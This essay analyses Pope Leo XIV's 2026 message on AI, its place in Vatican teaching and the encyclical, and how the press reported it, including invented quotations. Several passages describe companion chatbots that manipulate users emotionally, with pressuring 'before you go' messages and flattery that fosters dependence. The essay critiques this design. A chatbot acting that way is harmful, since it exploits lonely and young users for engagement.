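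Knowing that a chatbot isn't human may even strengthen a user's attachment to it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that people confide in chatbots because software will not judge them or gossip, and that confiding makes them feel closer to the chatbot. They also fear that frequent reminders could distress isolated users by repeatedly telling them that their only comfort isn't human. In the worst cases, they think, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They have not tested this and ask for research on when reminders help.

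Their warning applies more to the repeated notices required by some of the new laws than to a school lesson, which a pupil hears with others and at a calmer moment. Leo also wants people to understand "the psychological mechanisms involved", not only that chatbots are machines. A girl who has learned why a companion chatbot writes "before you go" may recognise the trick, even if she remains fond of the character. This is plausible, but a trial would have to follow pupils who use companions for months to test it.

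How companies describe chatbots also affects how people understand them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that introducing an LLM as a companion changes which mental abilities people think it has. A teacher with two hours a year to explain that chatbots are tools has to counter what students may hear every evening from an app presented as a girlfriend.

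### Who carries the burden

Critics of AI literacy can object that it makes users responsible for dangers that companies create. A company that sells an addictive product has good reason to support lessons in self-control, because the lessons cost it little and don't require it to change the product.

The message as a whole answers much of this objection. Leo lists the duties of platforms, developers and lawmakers before he mentions education, and he wants schools to teach how the AI economy works, which companies may not welcome. He could also have cited a precedent from the industrial revolution for combining education with regulation. The British Factory Act of 1833 required two hours of schooling a day for children in textile mills and limited their working hours.

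But Leo asks too much of individuals when he writes that people should learn to protect their image, face and voice "to prevent them from being used" in deepfakes. A girl whose classmate makes a sexual deepfake from her school photograph could not have prevented it by being better informed. The classmate needed the lesson, and the company that made the software could have blocked the request. Learning about "complaint options" helps her only if somebody has to act on her complaint.

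Design changes reach people whom courses miss. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that companion chatbots for teenagers show no jealousy or distress when a user leaves, and that users be able to delete what the chatbot remembers. Suppose a companion app sends messages pressuring its million users to stay, and they all give in equally often. A course that reaches 200,000 of them and halves how often they give in would prevent 10% of the cases. The company could prevent all of them by removing the messages.

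## How the message fits with Vatican teaching before and after it

Much of Leo XIV's January message has precedents in Vatican teaching. Leo asked for lessons in AI, for example, as two Vatican departments had done a year earlier. Quoting Pope Francis, they wrote that such lessons should aim above all at critical thinking. The warning about affectionate chatbots is newer, and Leo revised it in his encyclical four months after the message.

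### The Rome Call and Francis's message

The Vatican's best-known early initiative on AI was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge rather than a piece of teaching. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that deals mainly with bioethics, launched it in February 2020, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The signatories also agreed that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and that nobody should use AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable. Leo shares both concerns, but the Rome Call came almost three years before ChatGPT, when few people had a chatbot they might become attached to.

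Pope Francis came closer to Leo's theme in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, his World Day message of January 2024. He wrote about deepfakes, which had also targeted him, and said the technology of simulation becomes perverse "when it distorts our relationship with others and with reality". He feared echo chambers, the loss of journalism on the ground, and a future in which "a select few can condition the thought of others". Leo raises all of these concerns again in his message.

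Francis put many of his proposals as questions, eleven of them in one paragraph, and Leo answers several. Francis asked how to make clear whether a video shows an event or simulates it, and Leo wants clear marking. Leo also asks developers to be open about their design principles, in answer to Francis's question about how to make the criteria behind algorithms more transparent. The January message leaves out Francis's call for a binding international treaty on AI and his questions about its energy use and access for developing countries, though Leo took up energy and global inequality in the encyclical.

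### Companionship in *Antiqua et Nova*

Francis was mainly concerned with information, such as whether a picture is real and who controls what people read. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture issued in January 2025, also discusses companionship. It says that some people have turned to AI for company "or even emotional bonds", but that no AI application can really feel empathy, because emotions involve a person's whole life, including the body. It also warns that people who replace God and others with technology risk exchanging real relationships for "a lifeless image".

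The departments also argue that a child used to chatbots may begin to treat people in the same transactional way, for instance by seeing a teacher as a mere dispenser of information. Leo does not repeat this argument in January. The harm does not require attachment, since a boy who feels nothing for his homework chatbot could still learn from it that a conversation is a way of getting what he wants.

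Most of the January passage on chatbots therefore has a precedent. The Vatican note even warns that powerful companies can exercise "forms of control as subtle as they are invasive". But in the note, this control concerns consciences and elections, while people seek out AI companions because they are lonely. Leo connects hidden control with AI companions, writing that a chatbot's affection can itself influence people because it reaches them in private and shapes how they feel. This makes the chatbot's manner and its designers' choices a moral question.

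Leo also asks more of lawmakers than the departments did. They wanted "careful oversight" where AI deceives people in education or in relationships, including sexual ones. Leo wants regulation to protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots, which can affect even those who know they are talking to one. In his November 2025 address on AI and children, he had asked governments for safeguards against the manipulation of the young, but his January message refers to "individuals" without specifying an age.

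### The theologians' document of March 2026

The International Theological Commission finished *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) before the message came out, but the document was published afterwards. The commission, whose theologians advise the Vatican's doctrine department, discussed the subject from 2022 and approved the text in 2025. The department authorised publication on 9 February 2026, and the document appeared on 4 March, according to *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (Mares, 2026). It probably resembles the message in places because both draw on the same earlier teaching.

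The Commission is most interested in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. Its pages on digital relationships deal more with social media than with AI companions. It writes that people online often have contacts without bonds, and that their constant need for recognition is a symptom of being unsure who they are.

The Commission also describes a religious parallel to Leo's "world of mirrors". It fears that digital religion will replace the living God with a "virtual God". To describe this, it uses the same Genesis phrase about image and likeness that Leo applies to people surrounded by AI systems. In the extreme cases it cites, people ask for virtual blessings and exorcisms. Leo's refusal to authorise an AI copy of himself fits this concern, since such a copy would have made software a spiritual guide.

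### Simulated friendship in the encyclical

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) refers readers to earlier texts on AI instead of trying to survey AI himself. His footnote lists *Antiqua et Nova*, several of Francis's statements, *Quo vadis, humanitas?* and the January message, so the message remains part of the background to the encyclical. But he treats imitated friendship differently in the encyclical than in the message.

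| | January message | Encyclical |
|---|---|---|
| Possible benefit | It "can be entertaining" | It can be "engaging and at times genuinely helpful" |
| People it misleads | Particularly "the most vulnerable" | "Less discerning users" |
| Main danger | It shapes emotions unseen and takes the place of friends | People may gradually lose the desire for human bonds |
| Task for the law | Protect individuals from emotional attachment to chatbots | Protect minors online, with age limits and duties for service providers |

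The Vatican departments had accepted that AI could do good by helping people connect with one another. In paragraph 100 of the encyclical, Leo goes further and grants that the imitation itself is sometimes "helpful", which agrees with the experiments in which chatbots relieved loneliness. He adds that it is particularly risky where real relationships are lacking. People who lack them are often the ones who get the most relief, and he does not say how they should weigh that relief against the risk.

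Leo also writes that the danger is "not so much" that people will mistake the machine for a person as that they may stop wanting human company. This describes companion apps better than the January message's emphasis on deception, because most people who love a chatbot know it is a machine.

Such a loss would be hard to detect. Psychologists usually understand loneliness as a gap between the relationships people want and those they have. Suppose a man wants to see friends eight times a month but sees them twice. He would stop being lonely if a chatbot encouraged him and he began seeing them eight times, or if, after a year with the chatbot, he wanted to see them only twice. His score on a loneliness questionnaire would improve equally in both cases.

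The finding that chatbots relieve loneliness therefore neither refutes nor supports Leo's fear. The British experiment found that friendly chatbots made people more interested in future AI companionship, but people can want more AI companionship without wanting fewer friends. To test the claim in paragraph 100, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use an AI companion or go without one, and ask both groups over many months how much they want to see other people.

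*The Seduction of Simulation*, an essay in the American religious magazine First Things, suggests that Leo is still too confident. It argues that he seems to assume people do not want to be dehumanised, even though virtual friends offer company that requires no sacrifice. That may be a fair criticism of the encyclical as a whole, but in paragraph 100 Leo does consider that people could stop wanting real companionship.

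### Why Leo thinks AI cannot be a friend

In January Leo called AI's empathy a simulation without giving reasons. He gives them in paragraph 99 of the encyclical, where he writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships, so they do not know "from within" what friendship means. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, considers this point about the finite body central to his distinction between human and artificial intelligence. It is also a stronger basis for that distinction than faces and voices, which software can copy.

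It does not settle the matter, though. One paragraph earlier, Leo writes that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that the systems' internal representations and processes remain unknown. That raises the question of how he can be sure that nothing in them amounts to feeling. He could reply that feeling requires a living body, whatever calculations a system performs. Many philosophers would agree, but others think that being organised in the right way is enough for a system to feel, and the encyclical contains no argument against them.

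### Alignment and the power of a few companies

Leo devoted two sentences of his January message to the power of AI companies. He explains that power in the encyclical, writing that private companies, more than states, often control platforms, data and computing power, and so decide who gets access and what people see. He argues that private owners should not have sole control of data, since many people contribute to it, and he wants societies to find ways to manage it as a shared good. He also writes about people the January message doesn't mention, such as poorly paid workers who label data and children who crush the materials from which rare earths come.

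His most original argument here concerns "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Leo does not reject alignment, but he says that making AI more moral is "not enough" when only a few people decide what counts as moral. Suppose a company successfully trains its chatbot never to encourage emotional dependence. Its users are safer, but the company has also decided, for perhaps hundreds of millions of people, how much comfort is too much, and a widow who disagrees has no one to appeal to. Leo wants the ethical frameworks behind such decisions to be open to public discussion and subject to shared standards of justice.

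A developer could object that somebody has to choose a chatbot's manner before it goes on sale, and that public debate is slow. Governments may also choose badly, as China's ban on "historical nihilism" in companion chatbots suggests. Leo proposes involving communities and independent organisations as well as the state. This follows from subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over decisions that smaller ones can make. He does not explain how a parish or a trade union could influence how a model is trained.

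Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted part of Leo's case at the launch of the encyclical. He said that developers work under pressures such as competition and money, and that they need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. This admission is welcome, but a company can listen to every critic and still make the decision alone, and Leo asks for more than to be heard.

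Leo uses the word "disarm" to call for companies and countries to stop treating AI as a race for dominance, and to say that technical power does not give anyone a right to govern. He thinks regulation alone is not enough for this. He also writes that prudence may at times require adopting AI more slowly, and that politics should be able to slow things down. In January he had said only that the task was to guide innovation, not to stop it. Slowing down is compatible with that but is a stronger demand.

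The idea of disarming AI contains some tension. Leo wants to free the technology from both monopolies and "armed" competition, but the usual way to weaken a monopoly is to let in more competitors, who may then race harder. Shared data and public computing centres might avoid this, because universities and smaller firms could use them without outspending the leading companies. Leo asks for data to become a common good, which fits this approach, but he leaves the details to others.

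### From media ethics to age limits

In January Leo asked media companies to put truth before attention. In the encyclical he turns much of this into proposals for public policy under the name "ecology of communication". He wants rules that protect personal data and make it clearer how platforms select content. He also wants support for serious journalism, and he says schools should teach pupils when not to use AI.

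In January Leo warned that AI could rewrite history, "including the history of the Church". In paragraph 138 he adds that Christian communities have not always been honest about the facts, and he thanks the journalists who exposed abuse. This makes his warning more convincing, because a suspicious reader might otherwise have thought he was protecting an institution with things to hide.

The part on children is the most specific. Leo XIV cites psychological and psychiatric research linking early, unsupervised use of devices and social media to problems with sleep, attention and emotions. Much of that research is correlational, the same weakness found in the studies of heavy chatbot users. He calls it appropriate for legislators to set age limits, hold service providers accountable and protect minors from sexual exploitation online, but he does not name an age or specify which services he means.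 He wants providers involved because families should not carry "the whole burden of control". This corrects the impression, given by parts of the January message, that people mostly have to protect themselves.

Paragraph 142 of the encyclical is about minors and digital services generally, and Leo does not mention attachment to chatbots there. His position in the encyclical is therefore closer to the new laws in California and New York than to China's. He has not withdrawn his January sentence about attachment, but the January message gives lawmakers clearer support for protecting adults from their chatbots than these paragraphs do.

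### The September remarks and the 2027 theme

Leo has since spoken about a larger danger from AI. On 28 September 2026, on the flight home from France, he told journalists that he was not in "panic mode" but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. According to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), he wants to make sure that AI does not reach a point "where it could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation", and he was "relatively optimistic" that this could be avoided. He also said that the Vatican had formed a commission on AI, at first to coordinate its own use of the technology, and that people from many fields had contacted the Vatican since the encyclical.

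The January message does not mention the destruction of humanity. In 2024 Francis had asked readers to set aside "catastrophic predictions and their numbing effects". *Antiqua et Nova* says that existential risk deserves serious attention, but it treats misuse by people with bad intentions as more pressing. Leo has given the subject more prominence. Still, a pope's answer to a reporter on a plane carries far less weight than an encyclical, and he proposed no particular policy.

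The next day the Vatican announced that the 2027 World Day will be about the attention economy, the business of capturing people's time and selling it to advertisers. Glatz (2026), in *Pope Leo’s communications day theme highlights risks of the ‘attention economy’*, quotes the Vatican's communication department, which called on people to rediscover "a genuinely healthy attention" in an age of clickbait. If the Vatican keeps to its usual calendar, Leo will publish his message for that day around 24 January 2027.

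The theme continues his January criticism of algorithms designed to gain "a few extra seconds of attention". It also follows from paragraph 170 of the encyclical, where he writes that those who design or finance services that exploit people's weaknesses are morally responsible for them. Attention and affection are separate concerns, however. People can spend an evening watching a video feed they do not care about, while participants in the British experiment became attached to a chatbot they used for five to ten minutes on weekdays. A service could take up far less of its users' time and still keep them strongly attached.

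### Whether the teaching changed

Several Catholic scholars emphasise continuity. The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026), who spoke at the encyclical's launch, presented it as continuing *Laudato Si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. She says Francis warned against measuring human worth by usefulness, and Leo now says that people must safeguard the human to overcome this way of thinking. Carbajo-Núñez (2026), in an article named after the Commission's document, *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, similarly connects that document with Paul VI's 1967 teaching on the development "of every man and of the whole man", and with Francis's view that care for the environment needs "an adequate anthropology". On this reading, Leo's phrase "not technological, but anthropological" applies an older idea to a new subject.

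The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, on the website ecumenism.net, finds a "substantive shift" between *Antiqua et Nova* and the encyclical. It points to the encyclical's broader scope and greater authority, since Leo moved the subject from a note by two departments into a papal encyclical. The change in authority is real, because Catholics owe an encyclical more deference than a departmental note, but it does not alter the content of the teaching. For example, when Leo XIV denies that AI is morally neutral, his footnote refers to *Antiqua et Nova*, and Francis had written in 2024 that algorithms are not neutral.

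The documents use "tool" in two senses, so they can seem to disagree about whether AI is one. The Vatican departments call it "a tool, not a person", meaning that it isn't someone, and in January Leo wanted people to treat it as a tool. The International Theological Commission writes that digital technology is no longer just a tool but an environment, and Leo says much the same in the encyclical. He means that the choices of AI's makers, such as the manner a company gives a chatbot, affect people before anyone decides how to use it. This is consistent with saying that AI is not a person.

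In his encyclical, Leo recalls that fifteenth-century popes permitted the enslavement of "infidels" and that the Church clearly and universally condemned slavery only in the nineteenth century, and he asks for pardon. Doctrine on AI has not changed in this way. In both 2020 and 2026, the Vatican taught that people have a dignity that machines lack and that technology should serve them. Leo has changed his judgement of where the danger lies and what to do about it. Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, observes that some readers found a cautious moral reflection in the encyclical and others a sweeping critique of concentrated power. The text supports both readings, because Leo became milder about chatbots that imitate friendship and harsher about the companies that control them.

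## How the message was reported and received

The January message had a quieter reception than *Magnifica Humanitas*, which readers argued over as soon as it appeared. News organisations reported it, Catholic writers praised it, and hardly anyone seems to have published a sustained criticism of the message.

### What different outlets led with

CNN and Business Insider led with affectionate chatbots. Lamb's CNN report, *Pope Leo warns of 'overly affectionate' AI chatbots*, opened with the danger of a chatbot becoming "an emotional crutch". In the official English text, the sentence about affectionate chatbots is 30 words long. The whole passage on simulated relationships, including the "world of mirrors", takes up about 165 of some 2,000 words, or 8%. Affectionate chatbots were still a reasonable choice of headline, because they were the newest part of Leo XIV's message and the easiest to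 explain to someone who doesn't follow the Vatican.

Catholic News Service began its report with human creativity, talents and critical thinking, which matches the first part of the message. It discussed affectionate chatbots only after covering social media feeds, the use of AI as an oracle, art and virtual influencers.

Lamb reports Leo's request for regulation but leaves out his request for AI literacy. Of these requests, Catholic News Service covers only the one for literacy, so its readers could have concluded that Leo wanted people to solve the problem through better habits. Guzik's OSV News report covers both but doesn't quote the sentence that CNN led with.

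Guzik also called the message "programmatic" and compared it with Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution. She was right about its importance, since Leo XIV later cited it in his encyclical. The comparison with Leo XIII fits less well, because *Rerum Novarum* was about wages, property and workers' associations, while the January message covers little about work beyond the jobs of artists and journalists. The comparison fits Leo XIV's encyclical better, since the encyclical also covers the workers behind AI.

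### Wrong dates and invented quotations

Some reports placed the World Day on Saturday 24 January, the day Leo released the message. WIBC, an Indianapolis radio station, for example, referred to "Saturday's World Day of Social Communications". *Pope Leo XIV brings not peace but a sword to AI oligarchs*, in the games magazine PC Gamer, gave the correct date. In India, the Jesuit and human rights activist Prakash (2026) gave the right day but the wrong year.

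A more important mistake concerns polarisation, which Leo blames mainly on social media feeds. Prakash, PC Gamer and Malay Mail's *‘Authentic relationships at risk’* (2026) attribute it to AI. The mistake is understandable, because Leo adds in the next paragraph that relying on AI makes matters worse, and feed algorithms often use AI. But the experiments on polarisation tested feeds, so anyone citing them against chatbots would be using evidence about a different kind of software.

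Several outlets also quoted words that Leo did not write. Malay Mail quoted him as saying that the challenge "is a matter of protecting human identity and authentic relationships". This sentence is in neither the official English text nor the Italian original, and is probably a paraphrase of "not technological, but anthropological". The Daily Mail quoted him as saying that technology must serve the human person and not replace it, but those words come from a headline on the website of the bishops of England and Wales. Both sentences are fair summaries.

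The Daily Mail went further and described the message as a plea to young men about online girlfriends. The message mentions neither young men nor girlfriends. Leo's warning applies just as much to a widow who talks to a chatbot every evening, and readers who thought it was aimed at young men might not have realised that it also applied to them.

*Leone XIV mette in guardia sull’IA che erode l’amore autentico* (Ciacci, 2026), an article in a conservative Italian Catholic daily, gives the message the wrong title and quotes Leo as condemning a "digital intimacy" that erodes the human capacity for authentic love. Leo did not write this in January, but Ciacci builds much of his article on the phrase and tells readers that the pope is not exaggerating. Leo came closer to this claim in May, when he wrote that people might lose the desire for human bonds.

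The least reliable account is *The Vatican's Stance on Digital Intimacy*, on the AI news site Creati.ai. It has Leo announce "a new epoch where machines do not merely calculate, but console", and credits him with three detailed proposals for regulation:

- chatbots would have to disclose regularly that they are not human
- companies could not design them for "emotional retention"
- companion services would need stricter age checks, as well as safeguards for users with a history of mental illness

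None of these proposals is in the message, and neither is the phrase "siren song of soulless validation", which the article attributes to Leo. The proposals are believable because they resemble laws that American states have passed. The article reports that people are already calling them the "Leo Guidelines", but a lawmaker who cited them would be unable to produce the text.

Honest reports vary in wording because translations differ, but that doesn't explain sentences with no counterpart in the Italian. The Vatican's text is free online, and readers can check a quotation against it in about a minute.

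### What Catholic writers made of it

Many Catholic writers treated the message as advice about how people should behave, with or without AI. *Archbishop Martin* (Martin, 2026), a World Day statement by the Irish bishops' head of communications, called AI a "courageous choice" of subject. That is generous, since Francis had chosen it for the World Day two years earlier. Archbishop Eamon Martin is more original when he applies the message to the Church. He wants parish communication to be hospitable and "not merely administrative", and writes that a person is made in God's image before being "a complainant, or a 'case'".

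Anyone can act on that without waiting for a law, but a parish that teaches a boy to listen to his friends still can't stop an app from asking him to stay when he says goodnight. Martin does not mention the companies that design chatbots or the lawmakers who could restrain them, although Leo gives both tasks.

Sister Hosea Rupprecht, writing for OSV News, illustrates the message with her attempt to learn American Sign Language. An app taught her vocabulary, but she understood the language better only after she joined a group that practised signing together. She doesn't present the app as a mistake, since it prepared her to talk to people. Leo would presumably judge a chatbot by whether it does the same. Her example also makes up for Leo's emphasis on voices, because sign language doesn't depend on them.

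Dailey (2026), in *AI is not our friend*, reads the message as describing two "disorders": people rely on AI as if it knew everything, and AI increasingly imitates human affection. Father Thomas Dailey, who teaches social communications at a seminary in the Archdiocese of Philadelphia, illustrates the first with drivers who use GPS on roads they know and writers who let Grammarly fix their mistakes. These examples are mild, since a driver who follows directions still decides where to go. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage may be letting it make the decision.

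Terry Mattingly, a columnist on religion and fellow in communications at Saint Constantine College in Houston, focuses more on worship. In Religion Unplugged's *Pope Leo Tackles Bots, Belief And Faith In The Digital Age*, he discusses the message alongside the "Church of Molt", a religion that AI agents produced on a platform where people could read but not post. He also compares people bent over their phones to people at prayer, but the posture proves little, since people also bend over books and knitting. Mattingly takes his account of the bots' doctrines from Grok, another chatbot, although the pope's message asks people always to check what AI tells them.

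Ciacci's theological argument doesn't depend on the false quotation. He writes that a teenager who thinks the ideal relationship never involves contradiction or sacrifice has learned something false about people. The experiments with flattering chatbots lend this some support, because users became less willing to repair a quarrel. But Ciacci also requires an authentic relationship to be open to life, a phrase Catholics normally use about marriage and children. Most friendships wouldn't meet that requirement, so it can't distinguish a friend from a chatbot.

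The traditionalist site InfoVaticana printed the whole message with a neutral summary. Traditionalists had little to dislike in it, because Leo changes no doctrine or church practice, bases his case on Genesis and a Church Father, and mainly criticizes technology companies.

Prakash uses the message to challenge Catholic communicators in India. He asks how many of them have written about the revision of the country's electoral rolls, which he says is disenfranchising millions of legitimate citizens, or about the treatment of minorities, Dalits and indigenous peoples. In his reading, journalists can silence human voices without AI by ignoring them. This criticism, which Catholic editors could act on themselves, goes beyond Leo's immediate subject but follows from the pope's complaint about the decline of on-the-scene reporting.

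### The technology industry and campaigners

Leo's best-known clash with a technology investor came in November 2025, more than two months before the message was published. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked a post in which Leo had asked AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, then deleted his reply after a backlash. The best-documented response to Leo from inside a leading AI company is Christopher Olah's speech in May, which was about the encyclical, not this message.

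Guzik points out that *TIME* had already named Leo one of the "thinkers" on its 2025 list of influential people in AI. In his message, Leo used the same magazine's "Architects of AI" to identify the industry's most powerful people.

PC Gamer's writer, who has "many possible qualms" about the Catholic Church, agreed with Leo about loneliness and AI-made art. This agreement is a small sign that Leo's argument about art can persuade people who do not share his faith. The writer was less confident in the remedies, saying that making them work "would take a miracle". The article also jokingly calls the message "ex cathedra", the term for a pope's most solemn teaching, which a World Day message is not.

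Among child-safety campaigners, Megan Garcia had the closest connection to Leo, but she does not seem to have commented publicly on his message. Guzik writes that Garcia and other parents "can be encouraged" by it, but this is Guzik's own view. Guzik also quotes Garcia about praying for a pope who would recognise the threat from unregulated AI, a remark Garcia made before the message. Guzik states as fact that a chatbot "groomed" Garcia's son into suicide, which no court has established.

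### Objections that critics could have raised

The lack of criticism does not prove that everyone agreed with the message, because few people argue with a short annual text that asks for honesty, cooperation and better schools, and secular scholars seem to have saved their comments for the encyclical. Several objections to it still deserve an answer.

One criticism is that Leo is too negative. He welcomes the "opportunities" of AI, but the only practical benefit he describes is help with communication tasks. Christopher Altieri, writing for Crux on the World Day, had to supply his own examples, from archaeology and medicine to the science of brewing. A message about communication need not discuss medicine, but Leo also left out translation and live captions for deaf people, which are among the best things AI has done for communication.

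Leo is also vague about law, and the invented "Leo Guidelines" show how easily others can supply the details he leaves out. He has good reason not to draft statutes, because he writes for Catholics in almost every country, legal systems differ, and lawmakers know their own better than he does. But people who want very different laws can all quote his sentence about emotional attachment, including supporters of age limits and officials who want to decide which relationships adults may have with software.

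The most serious omission is the relief that chatbots can bring to lonely people. PC Gamer's writer calls AI "relationship methadone" and means it as an insult. But doctors prescribe methadone because it helps people addicted to opioids live more safely, so a lonely user could accept the comparison. Leo could reasonably reply that a doctor supervises the dose and does not profit when a patient takes more, while a company that sells a companion app may earn more when its users depend on it.

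A sceptic could also ask why an institution that concealed abuse should lecture anyone about truth. Leo addresses this only in the encyclical. Martin comes closer than the January message does when he includes "the face of the abused" among the faces that others hide or edit out. The Church's record is a reason to check what the Vatican says about itself, but it has no bearing on whether chatbots flatter people.

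### How Catholics marked 17 May

Church organisations in several countries marked World Communications Day, mostly by passing the message on. The Irish bishops offered resources for families and parishes. The Diocese of Hexham and Newcastle's *The theme of this year's World Communications Day* (2026) introduced extracts with the same summary as the bishops of England and Wales. The Catholic Military Ordinariate of Australia's *Are We Still Listening?* highlighted Leo's call for digital literacy. In Canada, Malkiewicz's *Why Catholic Communications Matter More Than Ever in 2026* (2026) explained that "social communications" is a much older and broader idea than social media. The Vatican held its conference on the message four days after World Communications Day.

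These notices show that the message reached church offices, but not how many parishioners heard about it. In Ireland and most of the United States, Catholics also celebrate the Ascension on the Sunday before Pentecost, so priests there already had another subject for their homilies.

### Whether the message influenced lawmakers or companies

The clearest evidence of political use comes from Michigan. In *Concern for Children Drives MCC Support for Bills Restricting AI Chatbots*, the Michigan Catholic Conference, which speaks for the state's bishops on public policy, quotes Leo's sentences on covert persuasion, simulated relationships and affectionate chatbots. It presents them as remarks about "AI companion chatbots", a term Leo does not use, and applies them to bills meant to protect children. This shows that the message gave Catholic lobbyists useful wording, but not that it changed any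 legislator's vote.

Catholic lobbyists in Washington and Minnesota give more credit to the encyclical. In National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, Anthony Granado, who represents the American bishops to politicians, says that policymakers are listening to Leo. Jason Adkins, of the Minnesota Catholic Conference, says that legislative staff asked his organisation's chaplain to lead a study group on *Magnifica Humanitas*. Both men have an interest in the Church's influence, though Adkins cites a specific request. Minnesota's legislature nonetheless failed to pass a bill, backed by the state's bishops, that would have banned minors from using chatbots for recreation.

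The dates also make it unlikely that the message had a large influence on regulation. New York's first companion law and California's SB 243 were already in force when Leo published it, and China had released a draft of its rules in December 2025. The message could have influenced later American laws, but the deaths of teenagers are enough to explain them. Those laws' rules against emotional dependence also protect only minors, while Leo set no age limit.

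There is no public evidence that any company changed a chatbot because of the message. Such evidence would be hard to find even if the message had an effect, since a developer who read it and made a chatbot less clingy would not need to mention the pope. Companies also faced lawsuits, new laws and bad publicity by then, any of which would explain such a change more easily.
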